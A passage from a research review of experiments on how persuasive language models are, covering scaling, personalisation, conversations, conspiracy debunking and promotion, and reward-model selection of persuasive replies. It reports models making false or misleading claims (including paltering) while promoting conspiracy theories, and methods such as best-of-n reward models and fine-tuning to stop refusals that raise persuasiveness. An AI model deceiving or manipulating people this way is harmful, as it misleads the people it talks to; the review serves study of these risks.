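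The researchers also offered an explanation for why larger models did better. They gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between averages of 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability, and emotional or moral language did not predict persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for the three-point score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Larger models may have been more persuasive largely because they more reliably wrote a coherent argument for the assigned side. The largest models already scored the maximum of 3, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on this measure.

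This explains the weak results from the smallest models rather well. It is less convincing as a prediction about future models, because any competent essay passes the test, which doesn't measure how much better a brilliant one is. Models may have little left to gain from coherence but still become more persuasive by making better arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they warned that the score might only be correlated with some other cause they hadn't measured.

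The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reported a scaling law and "an imminent ceiling". The published version is more cautious, reporting diminishing returns and saying that an effective ceiling may come soon.

The flattening has held up reasonably well, but the ceiling has had little direct testing. Large experiments since then have mostly used conversations, so they don't measure how well the newest models write a single message. Bai and colleagues found the language of GPT-3's and GPT-4's messages so similar that they expected similar effects, but nobody has tested this by showing both sets to readers. Size is also only one way to improve a model. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, cites evidence that specialised training can make a small open model at least as persuasive as a much larger one. None of the 24 models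 had been trained to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling for such models at roughly 12 pp and accepted that it could be higher for a model trained to persuade.

Their data also suggest that the choice of message matters more than the size of the model. After accounting for model and topic, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 pp, which is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in model size. With that much variation, a perfect judge who picked the best of five drafts would gain about 4 pp. The people who picked drafts for Bai and colleagues gained only about 0.9 pp across the two experiments, just short of statistical significance. The two studies used different topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a correlation of about 0.2 between what people thought would persuade and what did. AI judges did not solve this problem in 2024,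 when Anthropic found that its models' ratings of persuasiveness did not correlate well with human ones.

The same spread makes the comparison with the consultants less certain, because each side had only three messages for each position. With a standard deviation of 3.4 pp, the average effects of two sets of three messages would typically differ by almost 3 pp by chance, even if the writers were equally good.

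### Pooling the results

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) averages the results of experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders. It covers seven papers, selected from an initial 112, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. It includes Bai and colleagues' first two experiments and the propaganda study, which contributes 4,116 participants. Seven of the 12 comparisons used static messages and five used conversations, so the average mixes the two formats.

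Because the experiments used different scales, Hölbling and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human groups divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. The average was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If, for illustration, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, this interval runs from the AI being 1.2 pp less persuasive than people to 2.3 pp more persuasive. A whole message often shifts opinions by only 2 to 4 pp, so even the pooled results don't rule out a meaningful difference.

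The results behind the average also varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of this variation came from real differences between the experiments and the rest from chance. The AI model, the format and the topic each made no significant difference when tested alone, but combined in one statistical model they explained 82% of the variation between studies. Results favoured AI more in conversations than in static messages, and more on health topics than on politics. GPT-4 did better than Claude 3.

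The evidence for those details is weak. The combined model estimates five differences from only 12 results, and it implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may fit noise in the data. Two of the 12 results also rely on readers' ratings of how effective a message seemed, and a message can impress people without changing their minds.

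### What a single message can test

The weakest reading of Altman's prediction is that AI will persuade better than ordinary people. In experiments with static messages, GPT-3 was already about as persuasive as ordinary writers before he made the prediction, and the much stronger models of early 2024 were not clearly more persuasive than ordinary writers. There is far less evidence about professionals, and none about the best human writers.

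Finding that AI and human messages persuade equally well is only weak evidence against the prediction of superhuman persuasion, because 200 words leave little room to excel. Similarly, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a competent one. If the best possible message on a policy moves people only a few points further than an ordinary one, an AI far more skilled than any human would have only a small advantage, which a noisy experiment might miss.

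Experiments with static messages are better evidence about the cost of producing propaganda than about whether AI is superhuman at persuasion. After training on only 10,000 publicly available examples, Qwen1.5-7B wrote messages about as persuasive as those written by people. A group that wants human-level propaganda therefore doesn't need the most advanced AI or a staff of writers.

The format also removes most of the advantages that Burtell and Woodside expected AI to have, such as patience and the chance to check in repeatedly. The writer can't find out why a particular reader disagrees. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant gain from tailoring GPT-4's messages to a few facts known about the reader in advance. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political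 persuasion using AI*, did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although the larger experiment with GPT-4o found an advantage for conversation.

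## Experiments with personalised persuasion

Personalised persuasion adapts an argument to what the persuader knows about the listener, such as their age, politics or personality. Campaigns and advertisers have done this for years, often calling it microtargeting. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps, working out a person's psychological profile and then writing a message that suits it. Software could already estimate profiles from Facebook likes, social media posts and card spending, but people had to write the messages until language models could do it at almost no cost.

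Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) warn in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that combining generative AI with personality inference from text could create a "manipulation machine" that targets each person's vulnerabilities without human input. If they are right, AI could become more persuasive than humans by tailoring its arguments to each listener, even if those arguments were otherwise no better than a human's.

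The natural test is to have the same model write with and without the personal information:

gain from personalisation = effect of personalised message − effect of generic message

Many of the experiments compare something else, which explains a good part of the disagreement between them.

### Messages fitted to personality

Matz and colleagues ran seven small experiments with 1,788 people. In one, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts aimed at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants rated which advert in each pair was more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire. Each additional standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a 0.40 standard deviation stronger preference for the extraverted advert. Openness and conscientiousness showed similar links,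 but agreeableness did not.

The links were weaker when 471 people repeated the task. Matz and colleagues told some of these participants that AI had written the adverts, and told others that it had also tailored them to personality. Neither disclosure significantly changed the result. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political adverts (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

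Matching worked less consistently with other products and traits. The link with conscientiousness disappeared with adverts for Nike trainers. Appeals for climate action that invoked loyalty, fairness or authority worked better with people who held that value, but those that invoked purity or care did not.

People may also prefer one advert to another without changing their minds. Matz and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking what people would pay. In one experiment, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted offered $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted advert. But in a stricter, preregistered experiment (with its analysis fixed in advance), 320 people saw only one advert per topic. They rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on what they would pay for the phone or donate to a politician.

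Most of these experiments compared matched messages with mismatched ones. Only the last, with 297 people, compared tailored adverts with generic ones. Matz and colleagues count it as further evidence for personalisation. Simchon and colleagues also reported an advantage for political adverts tailored to personality.

### Debates against GPT-4

The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024). In the experiment, 900 Americans debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on topics such as school uniforms. A computer randomly assigned each person a topic and a side. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

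In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4's instructions were to use this information to write more convincing arguments.

Salvi and colleagues report their results as the odds that a participant ends the debate above a given level of agreement with their opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The baseline is a debate between two people without personal information.

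| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the result for GPT-4 with personal information differs significantly from the baseline.

Odds that are 81.2% higher are 1.812 times as high. For every 1.812 comparisons in which GPT-4 is more persuasive than a human, there is one in which the human is more persuasive:

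1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) = 64.4%

The 64.4% figure is the chance that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human when the two were not equally persuasive. Ties are common on a five-point scale. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons with 40 ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 and the human in about 21. The figure is therefore neither the share of people GPT-4 persuaded nor the share of all debates in which it did better. People often leave out the condition about ties. For example, *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* states only that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time.

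In a simpler analysis from the same study, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 pp on a 0–100 scale. The experiment had no control group, so it could not measure how far either kind of opponent moved people. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent, towards the side they had been told to argue. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore reflect how poorly the human debaters overcame this tendency.

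The experiment is weaker evidence about personalisation itself. GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans only when it had the personal information, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two versions of GPT-4. The original article reported a significant difference because of a calculation error, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected figure is 48.7% higher odds for the personalised version, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data are compatible with a large gain from personalisation or with none, and Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about crediting personalisation for GPT-4's lead.

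Results for strongly held views are also uncertain. On the ten topics where opinion was strongest, personalised GPT-4 had 64.2% higher odds than a human, but the interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%. Salvi and colleagues did find a significant advantage on these topics in their originally planned analysis, which left out the humans with personal information. Strength of opinion was averaged over 60 people in a separate survey, so a given participant may not have cared much about the topic.

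The human debaters had only a few minutes to read and use the personal information, and many had to defend a position they didn't hold. The second handicap may not have mattered much, since GPT-4 with personal information still did significantly better than people arguing for their own views.

### Experiments with little or no gain

Hackenburg and Margetts tested the fear more directly by adding each participant's details to the prompt GPT-4 used to write a political message. The tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones, so the researchers concluded that such models' influence may come from how persuasive their generic messages are.

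Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 more information than Salvi and colleagues did, including religion, income, occupation, place of residence and political ideology. Their two experiments, on immigration and on politics in schools, had 1,862 and 1,819 participants. GPT-4 argued against each person's view in one of four ways: a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" in which it encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. GPT-4 had the personal information in both kinds of conversation.

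Argyle and colleagues expected the generic message to do worst and the motivational interview to do best, but the interview was often the weakest and the other three approaches had similar effects. They put the typical effect at 2.5 to 4 pp and estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp between approaches. The experiments might therefore miss a 1 pp gain from tailoring, even though that would make a generic message that moves people by 3 pp a third more persuasive.

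The large British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found only a small gain from personalisation.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran two experiments comparing generic, tailored and deliberately mismatched donation appeals. They divided Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and human writers each wrote short social media posts for cancer charities. Every participant saw six posts and could divide a $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves. Tailored posts targeted the participant's own group and mismatched posts targeted the opposite kind of person, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

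In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for each generic post and 11.0% for each mismatched post. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent.

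Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts in both experiments and replaced the human ones. The new human writers addressed people like themselves, which the researchers think improved the human tailoring. The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between AI and human writers. But ratings of the AI posts in the second experiment suggest that the AI's tailoring added little. On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, tailored AI posts averaged 4.93, generic ones 4.94 and mismatched ones 4.55. If the researchers had compared only tailored and mismatched posts, as most of the personality experiments did, the AI's tailoring would have looked clearly successful.

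The AI posts also raised slightly more than the human ones overall. Each AI post received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for posts by writers trained in behavioural science. In the comparison with ordinary people competing for a prize, the AI posts received 13.3% each and the human posts 10.5%. These differences amount to a fraction of a cent of money the researchers had supplied, so they are weak evidence about how people give their own money, but they suggest that any advantage the AI had did not depend on tailoring.

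### Whether models work out what people value

A persuader can learn about people by asking them questions, as well as from a file of personal details. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, asks such questions. "Planning theory of mind" means working out what someone knows and wants, and using that to plan how to change their mind.

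One experiment used a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals. In a scenario about AI policy, each proposal might raise or lower safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all the effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them.

The designers arranged the effects so that the persuader must reveal some facts and withhold others. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the listener starts out preferring C. If the listener likes faster development and dislikes reduced safety, they will switch to A after learning that A speeds up development and C reduces safety. If the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the listener will choose B instead. To pick the right facts, the persuader must know what the listener values and already knows. Some persuaders could see this information on the screen, while others had to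 ask for it or infer it.

In one experiment, the listener was a simple program that answered questions honestly, volunteered no information and responded only to relevant facts. In another, the listener was a person playing an assigned role, and in the last, a person with their own views. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Listener | o3, values hidden | o3, values shown | Humans, values hidden | Humans, values shown |
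|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 used the listener's values well when it could see them, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (an average of 4.7, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues think o3 may rely on learned associations instead of a causal understanding of other minds. They acknowledge other explanations, such as weak multi-step planning or difficulty with such an uncooperative partner.

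When o3 could not see human listeners' values, it persuaded them about half the time and rarely asked what they valued. In the role-playing games, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts o3 revealed in these games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they volunteered what they wanted. The program also kept its original choice whenever two proposals seemed equally good, whereas people may have been willing to follow the persuader. People almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made, so o3 did not succeed by exploiting their mistakes.

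The rise from 43% to 94% among people with their own views suggests that knowing someone's values can help a great deal, but the 94% represents 17 of 18 games. The rise was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. They had excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the listener's first choice did not fit their survey answers. The rise from 51% to 66% in the role-playing games was not significant. The evidence is stronger that o3 can persuade people without first finding out what they value.

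### Why the findings differ

A simple invented example accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose there are two arguments for a policy, one economic and one moral, and half of the population responds better to each. The better argument for a given person moves them by 5 pp and the other by 3 pp. A persuader who knows nothing about the audience and picks at random will move people by 4 pp on average. With better information:

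gain over a random choice = (share of correct guesses − 0.5) × 2 pp

A persuader who always guesses correctly which of two arguments will work better on a person gains 1 percentage point. If age, education and party allow a correct guess only 60% of the time, the gain is 0.2 points, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. A generic message with room for both arguments would reduce the gain further.

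The right argument outperforms the wrong one by 2 pp, but personalisation could add at most 1 pp over choosing an argument at random. Experiments that use mismatched messages as their baseline are therefore useful for showing that people differ, but they exaggerate a campaign's gain from tailoring its messages.

Matz and colleagues found that matching messages to their recipients raised people's ratings of the messages more reliably than it raised the amount they were willing to pay, so experiments that rely on ratings are more likely to report a gain from personalisation.

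Models may also make poor use of the information they have. When Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise the main argument of each text, the summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped strongly. GPT-4 had apparently changed the presentation but kept roughly the same argument. Salvi and colleagues suspect that their personalised version raised different issues, since its writing style was no different, but they have not established this.

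The experiments provide little evidence that giving AI a few demographic facts about people makes it much more persuasive. They can't rule out gains of around 1 percentage point, which a campaign might still want because tailoring costs so little. Tailoring to personality may work better than tailoring to demographics, but most of the evidence for this comes from ratings or mismatched comparisons.

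### What richer data or memory might change

Hackenburg and Margetts leave open the possibility that personalisation can work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they point out that they tested one model with one style of instruction, and that their result may be a lower bound. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some hard-to-obtain piece of background information or repeated conversations might help where demographics did not.

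The most useful information for persuading someone is probably what they already believe about the topic and what would change their mind. Moore and colleagues showed persuaders something close to this, and o3 did best with it. An AI assistant that remembers months of conversations could have similar information about many subjects, in the user's own words. None of the experiments described here gave a model such a record. Researchers could test its effect by having the same model argue with similar users, with and without access to their past conversations.

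Giving a model more data about a person does not necessarily make its messages more persuasive. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) a fuller personality profile, it tended to add the traits together instead of combining them into a coherent message, so they used only each person's most distinctive trait. Newer models may do better. The data can also be wrong. Inferring personal details from someone's posts, as researchers did in a later experiment on Reddit, will sometimes produce mistakes, and Caffier and colleagues found that a message tailored to the wrong kind of person can do worse than a generic one.

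Conversation may also make a stored profile less valuable, because people often reveal what they care about as they talk. Memory would then help mainly with things they don't mention in that conversation, such as an argument that failed last month or a worry they have raised several times before.

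## Experiments with persuasive conversations

In a conversation, people state their objections and the persuader can answer them. A conversation also has room for more arguments than a leaflet. In the large British study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, conversations with AI averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while the written messages were 200 words long.

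The conversations changed people's views more than the written messages did. GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, had an effect of 6.9 pp with written messages and 3.60 pp more in conversation, a slightly larger gap than GPT-4o's. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear gain from conversation, but their experiments were much smaller, used an older model and covered only two topics. Any of these could explain the difference in results.

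It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the back-and-forth. A nine-minute conversation contains many more facts than a 200-word article, so a longer article might have narrowed the gap.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Influential psychological theories held that people believe in conspiracies to satisfy psychological needs, so evidence should do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because the evidence was not compelling enough and did not address each believer's own reasons.

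In two experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, randomly assigned to be about either that theory or something unrelated. When the conversation was about the theory, the model responded to the person's own evidence with counterarguments. Everyone then rated their belief again, and the researchers followed up with people in the first experiment after ten days and two months.

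Belief in the chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The conversations also weakened belief in unrelated conspiracy theories. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

The 20% reduction is relative to the starting belief, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 and changed by the average amount would end at 64, still above the midpoint. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reported that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist it interviewed, called the study an important step forward but did not think it refuted the psychological theories. He thought the needs behind the beliefs remained, and compared conspiracy theories to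 junk food that leaves people hungry.

*Science* later issued a formal warning to readers about the study's data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the journal they had not applied the same rules for screening participants in the article and in the published analysis. The three researchers reanalysed the data and say the findings stand, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 they released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the fall in belief is still about 20%. The researchers did the reanalysis themselves, but others can check it because the corrected data are public.

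Later experiments also support the result. *Just the facts* reports tests of eight variations of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories about events so recent that little debunking material existed. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another shortly after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the experiments had 1,514 participants and showed that a chatbot can counter such theories as they emerge.

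### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people about conspiracy theories without the factual advantage it has when debunking them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. After the final ratings, the researchers debriefed people who had been misled, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims.

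| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

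Changes in belief are in points on a 0–100 scale. In every row except the third, the instructions allowed the model to lie.

The experiments had no control group, so some of the change could be ordinary drift. Drift can't explain the main finding, though, because people were randomly assigned to two groups that moved in opposite directions. In the first experiment, the groups ended up 25.7 points apart. If both drifted equally, a fair estimate of the average effect in each direction is half that gap, or about 13 points.

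Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promoting a theory did, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The model convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs almost completely. A second conversation to correct the first lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than they had been at the start.

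People could not reliably tell that the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked it, but pooled ratings from all four experiments favoured the debunking chatbot. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation.

The instruction to be truthful cut the rise in belief by almost two-thirds, for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations the model did not make the case for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its arguments had 64% of their usual effect. Costello and colleagues emphasise the first reason, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the weaker arguments account for at least as much of the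 reduction.

Even a truthful model raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It did this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An example is mentioning a real cover-up without the context that makes it irrelevant. Fact-checkers who check claims one at a time will miss the false impression.

The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and average belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists this use, but only one of the four in this experiment had done so.

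Changes in private belief affected what people were willing to say in public more after debunking than after promotion. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 pp. Conversations promoting a theory raised it by less than 9 pp for Claude and Grok, just short of statistical significance, and had no clear effect for Gemini. People may be more careful about claims that could embarrass them. The experiment measured only stated intentions, and the later steps from opinion to action need separate experiments.

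### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their experiments to test whether persuasiveness comes mainly from making models larger or from special training or instructions. If it came mainly from size, it would rise roughly in step with models' other abilities, and Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion would arrive "well before" superhuman general intelligence would be hard to explain. If it came from special training or instructions, someone could raise it separately. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for 76,977 participations in total.

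| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training | 1.59 pp |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.50 pp |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open models | 2.32 pp |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | 0.26 pp (not significant) |
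| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Personalisation | 0.43 pp |

#### Size

The first row comes from 17 models whose initial training used widely different amounts of computation. When the researchers gave some open models (whose parameters anyone can download) identical later training, so that they differed in little but size, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 pp. A curve that could level off predicted the results no better than a straight line, so these conversations show no sign of the ceiling that the earlier experiment with written messages suggested.

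The relationship between model size and persuasiveness did not hold among commercial models, which companies train further using undisclosed methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 percentage points. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both probably much larger, had smaller effects of 10.51 and 9.05 points.

The clearest case is a direct comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, in which the March 2025 version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That difference is slightly larger than the 3.19 points that the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI presumably did not set out to make the model better at changing political opinions, and nobody outside the company can say which part of the new training caused the improvement.

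#### Training for persuasion

The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The simpler one was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but the resulting models were not measurably more persuasive.

The other method used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. It worked in four steps:

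1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with how far that person's opinion moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the change in opinion from the conversation so far.
3. Each time a participant wrote something, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

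Burtell and Woodside had listed the ability to choose among drafts as one of AI's advantages. For open models, using a reward model to choose raised an average effect of 7.3 percentage points by 2.32 points, or about a third. It added much less to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies. A group without much money could therefore match the persuasiveness of a leading model from the previous year, and a company's safeguards on its own products would not stop it. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a better reward model could make the replies even more persuasive, since theirs chose only among replies to the same instructions, not among different strategies.

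Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the opposite pattern, though with written texts instead of conversations. They trained a version of the same small Llama model in three stages. The first used conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model refusing requests to persuade. The second used arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, and the third trained the model to favour the arguments from that set that had moved readers more. 835 Americans then read texts on ten political issues. The second stage made the model more persuasive than the conspiracy-trained version by 0.30 standard deviations, while the third had no detectable further effect.

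The two results can be reconciled. Hackenburg's models could already hold a sensible conversation before they saw any persuasive examples, whereas Dalmiere's model had just been trained to write like conspiracy websites, so the second stage may mainly have taught it to argue properly again. The third stage's failure is also consistent with the reward model's success, because the third stage changed the model itself and reused arguments from the second stage instead of drawing on new evidence. Dalmiere and colleagues also found GPT-4's personalised texts no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is surprising given how well GPT-4 did against political consultants. They did not preregister the study. The study gives another reason to think persuasion is trainable, but little evidence about which method works best.

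#### Personal information

Personalisation had the smallest reliable effect. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and others also received nine details such as age, party and trust in AI. Averaged across methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 percentage point.

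This is the most precise estimate available, and it suggests that many earlier experiments found no effect because they were too small. It also covers people's views on the topic and their reasons for them, which the demographic experiments left out, but even this information added little.

### Facts, and whether they were true

Each model followed one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others described a technique, such as telling stories, pointing out that similar people agree, or moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. Another described deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before making a case.

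Models were most persuasive when instructed to focus on facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less effective than the basic instruction.

To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call "information density". GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' counts on a sample. The instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 pp. When instructed to focus on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Using the reward model also increased the number of claims the open models made.

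Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness among all the versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models. It is the best single explanation so far, but the experiment randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts also changes a model's tone and the kind of argument it makes. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is quite uncertain.

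Deep canvassing may still work when people use it, despite its weak results with AI. A model that spends several of its few turns listening has fewer left for arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find AI less empathetic than a human canvasser.

If persuasion depends on facts, AI has an advantage because it can produce relevant ones on almost any subject within seconds. A person with a good memory and a week to prepare might know 25 useful facts about one policy, but not about each of 707 policies.

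#### Accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

Accuracy mostly fell as persuasiveness rose:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it focused on facts, and 78% of the time otherwise.
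- That version's claims were also accurate 12.5 pp less often than those of the less persuasive August 2024 version.
- The reward model cost the open models 2.2 pp of accuracy.
- Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 pp and did not make models more persuasive.

Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which came out over two years earlier.

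Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the idea that false claims are a side effect of having to produce many facts than for the idea that they make a model more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts, for example, might run out of good ones. Telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, even though it could then invent exactly the evidence it needed. Across all the versions they tested, the number of false claims also made no difference once they accounted for the total number of claims.

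The test with fabricated information was weak, however, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the conspiracy experiments, the instruction to be truthful changed accuracy far more and reduced the model's ability to promote a theory. The difference in subject probably explains the different results. Most policies have real evidence on both sides, so an honest persuader can find true arguments for either, whereas someone who argues that the Earth is flat will soon need to make things up. More false claims also didn't always make a model more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, but Gemini raised belief in conspiracy theories by less.

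#### Everything at once

To estimate how persuasive AI might be with every method combined, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, training, instructions and personalisation. These had an average effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy, the effect was 26.1 pp. In the 500 conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, compared with the usual 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

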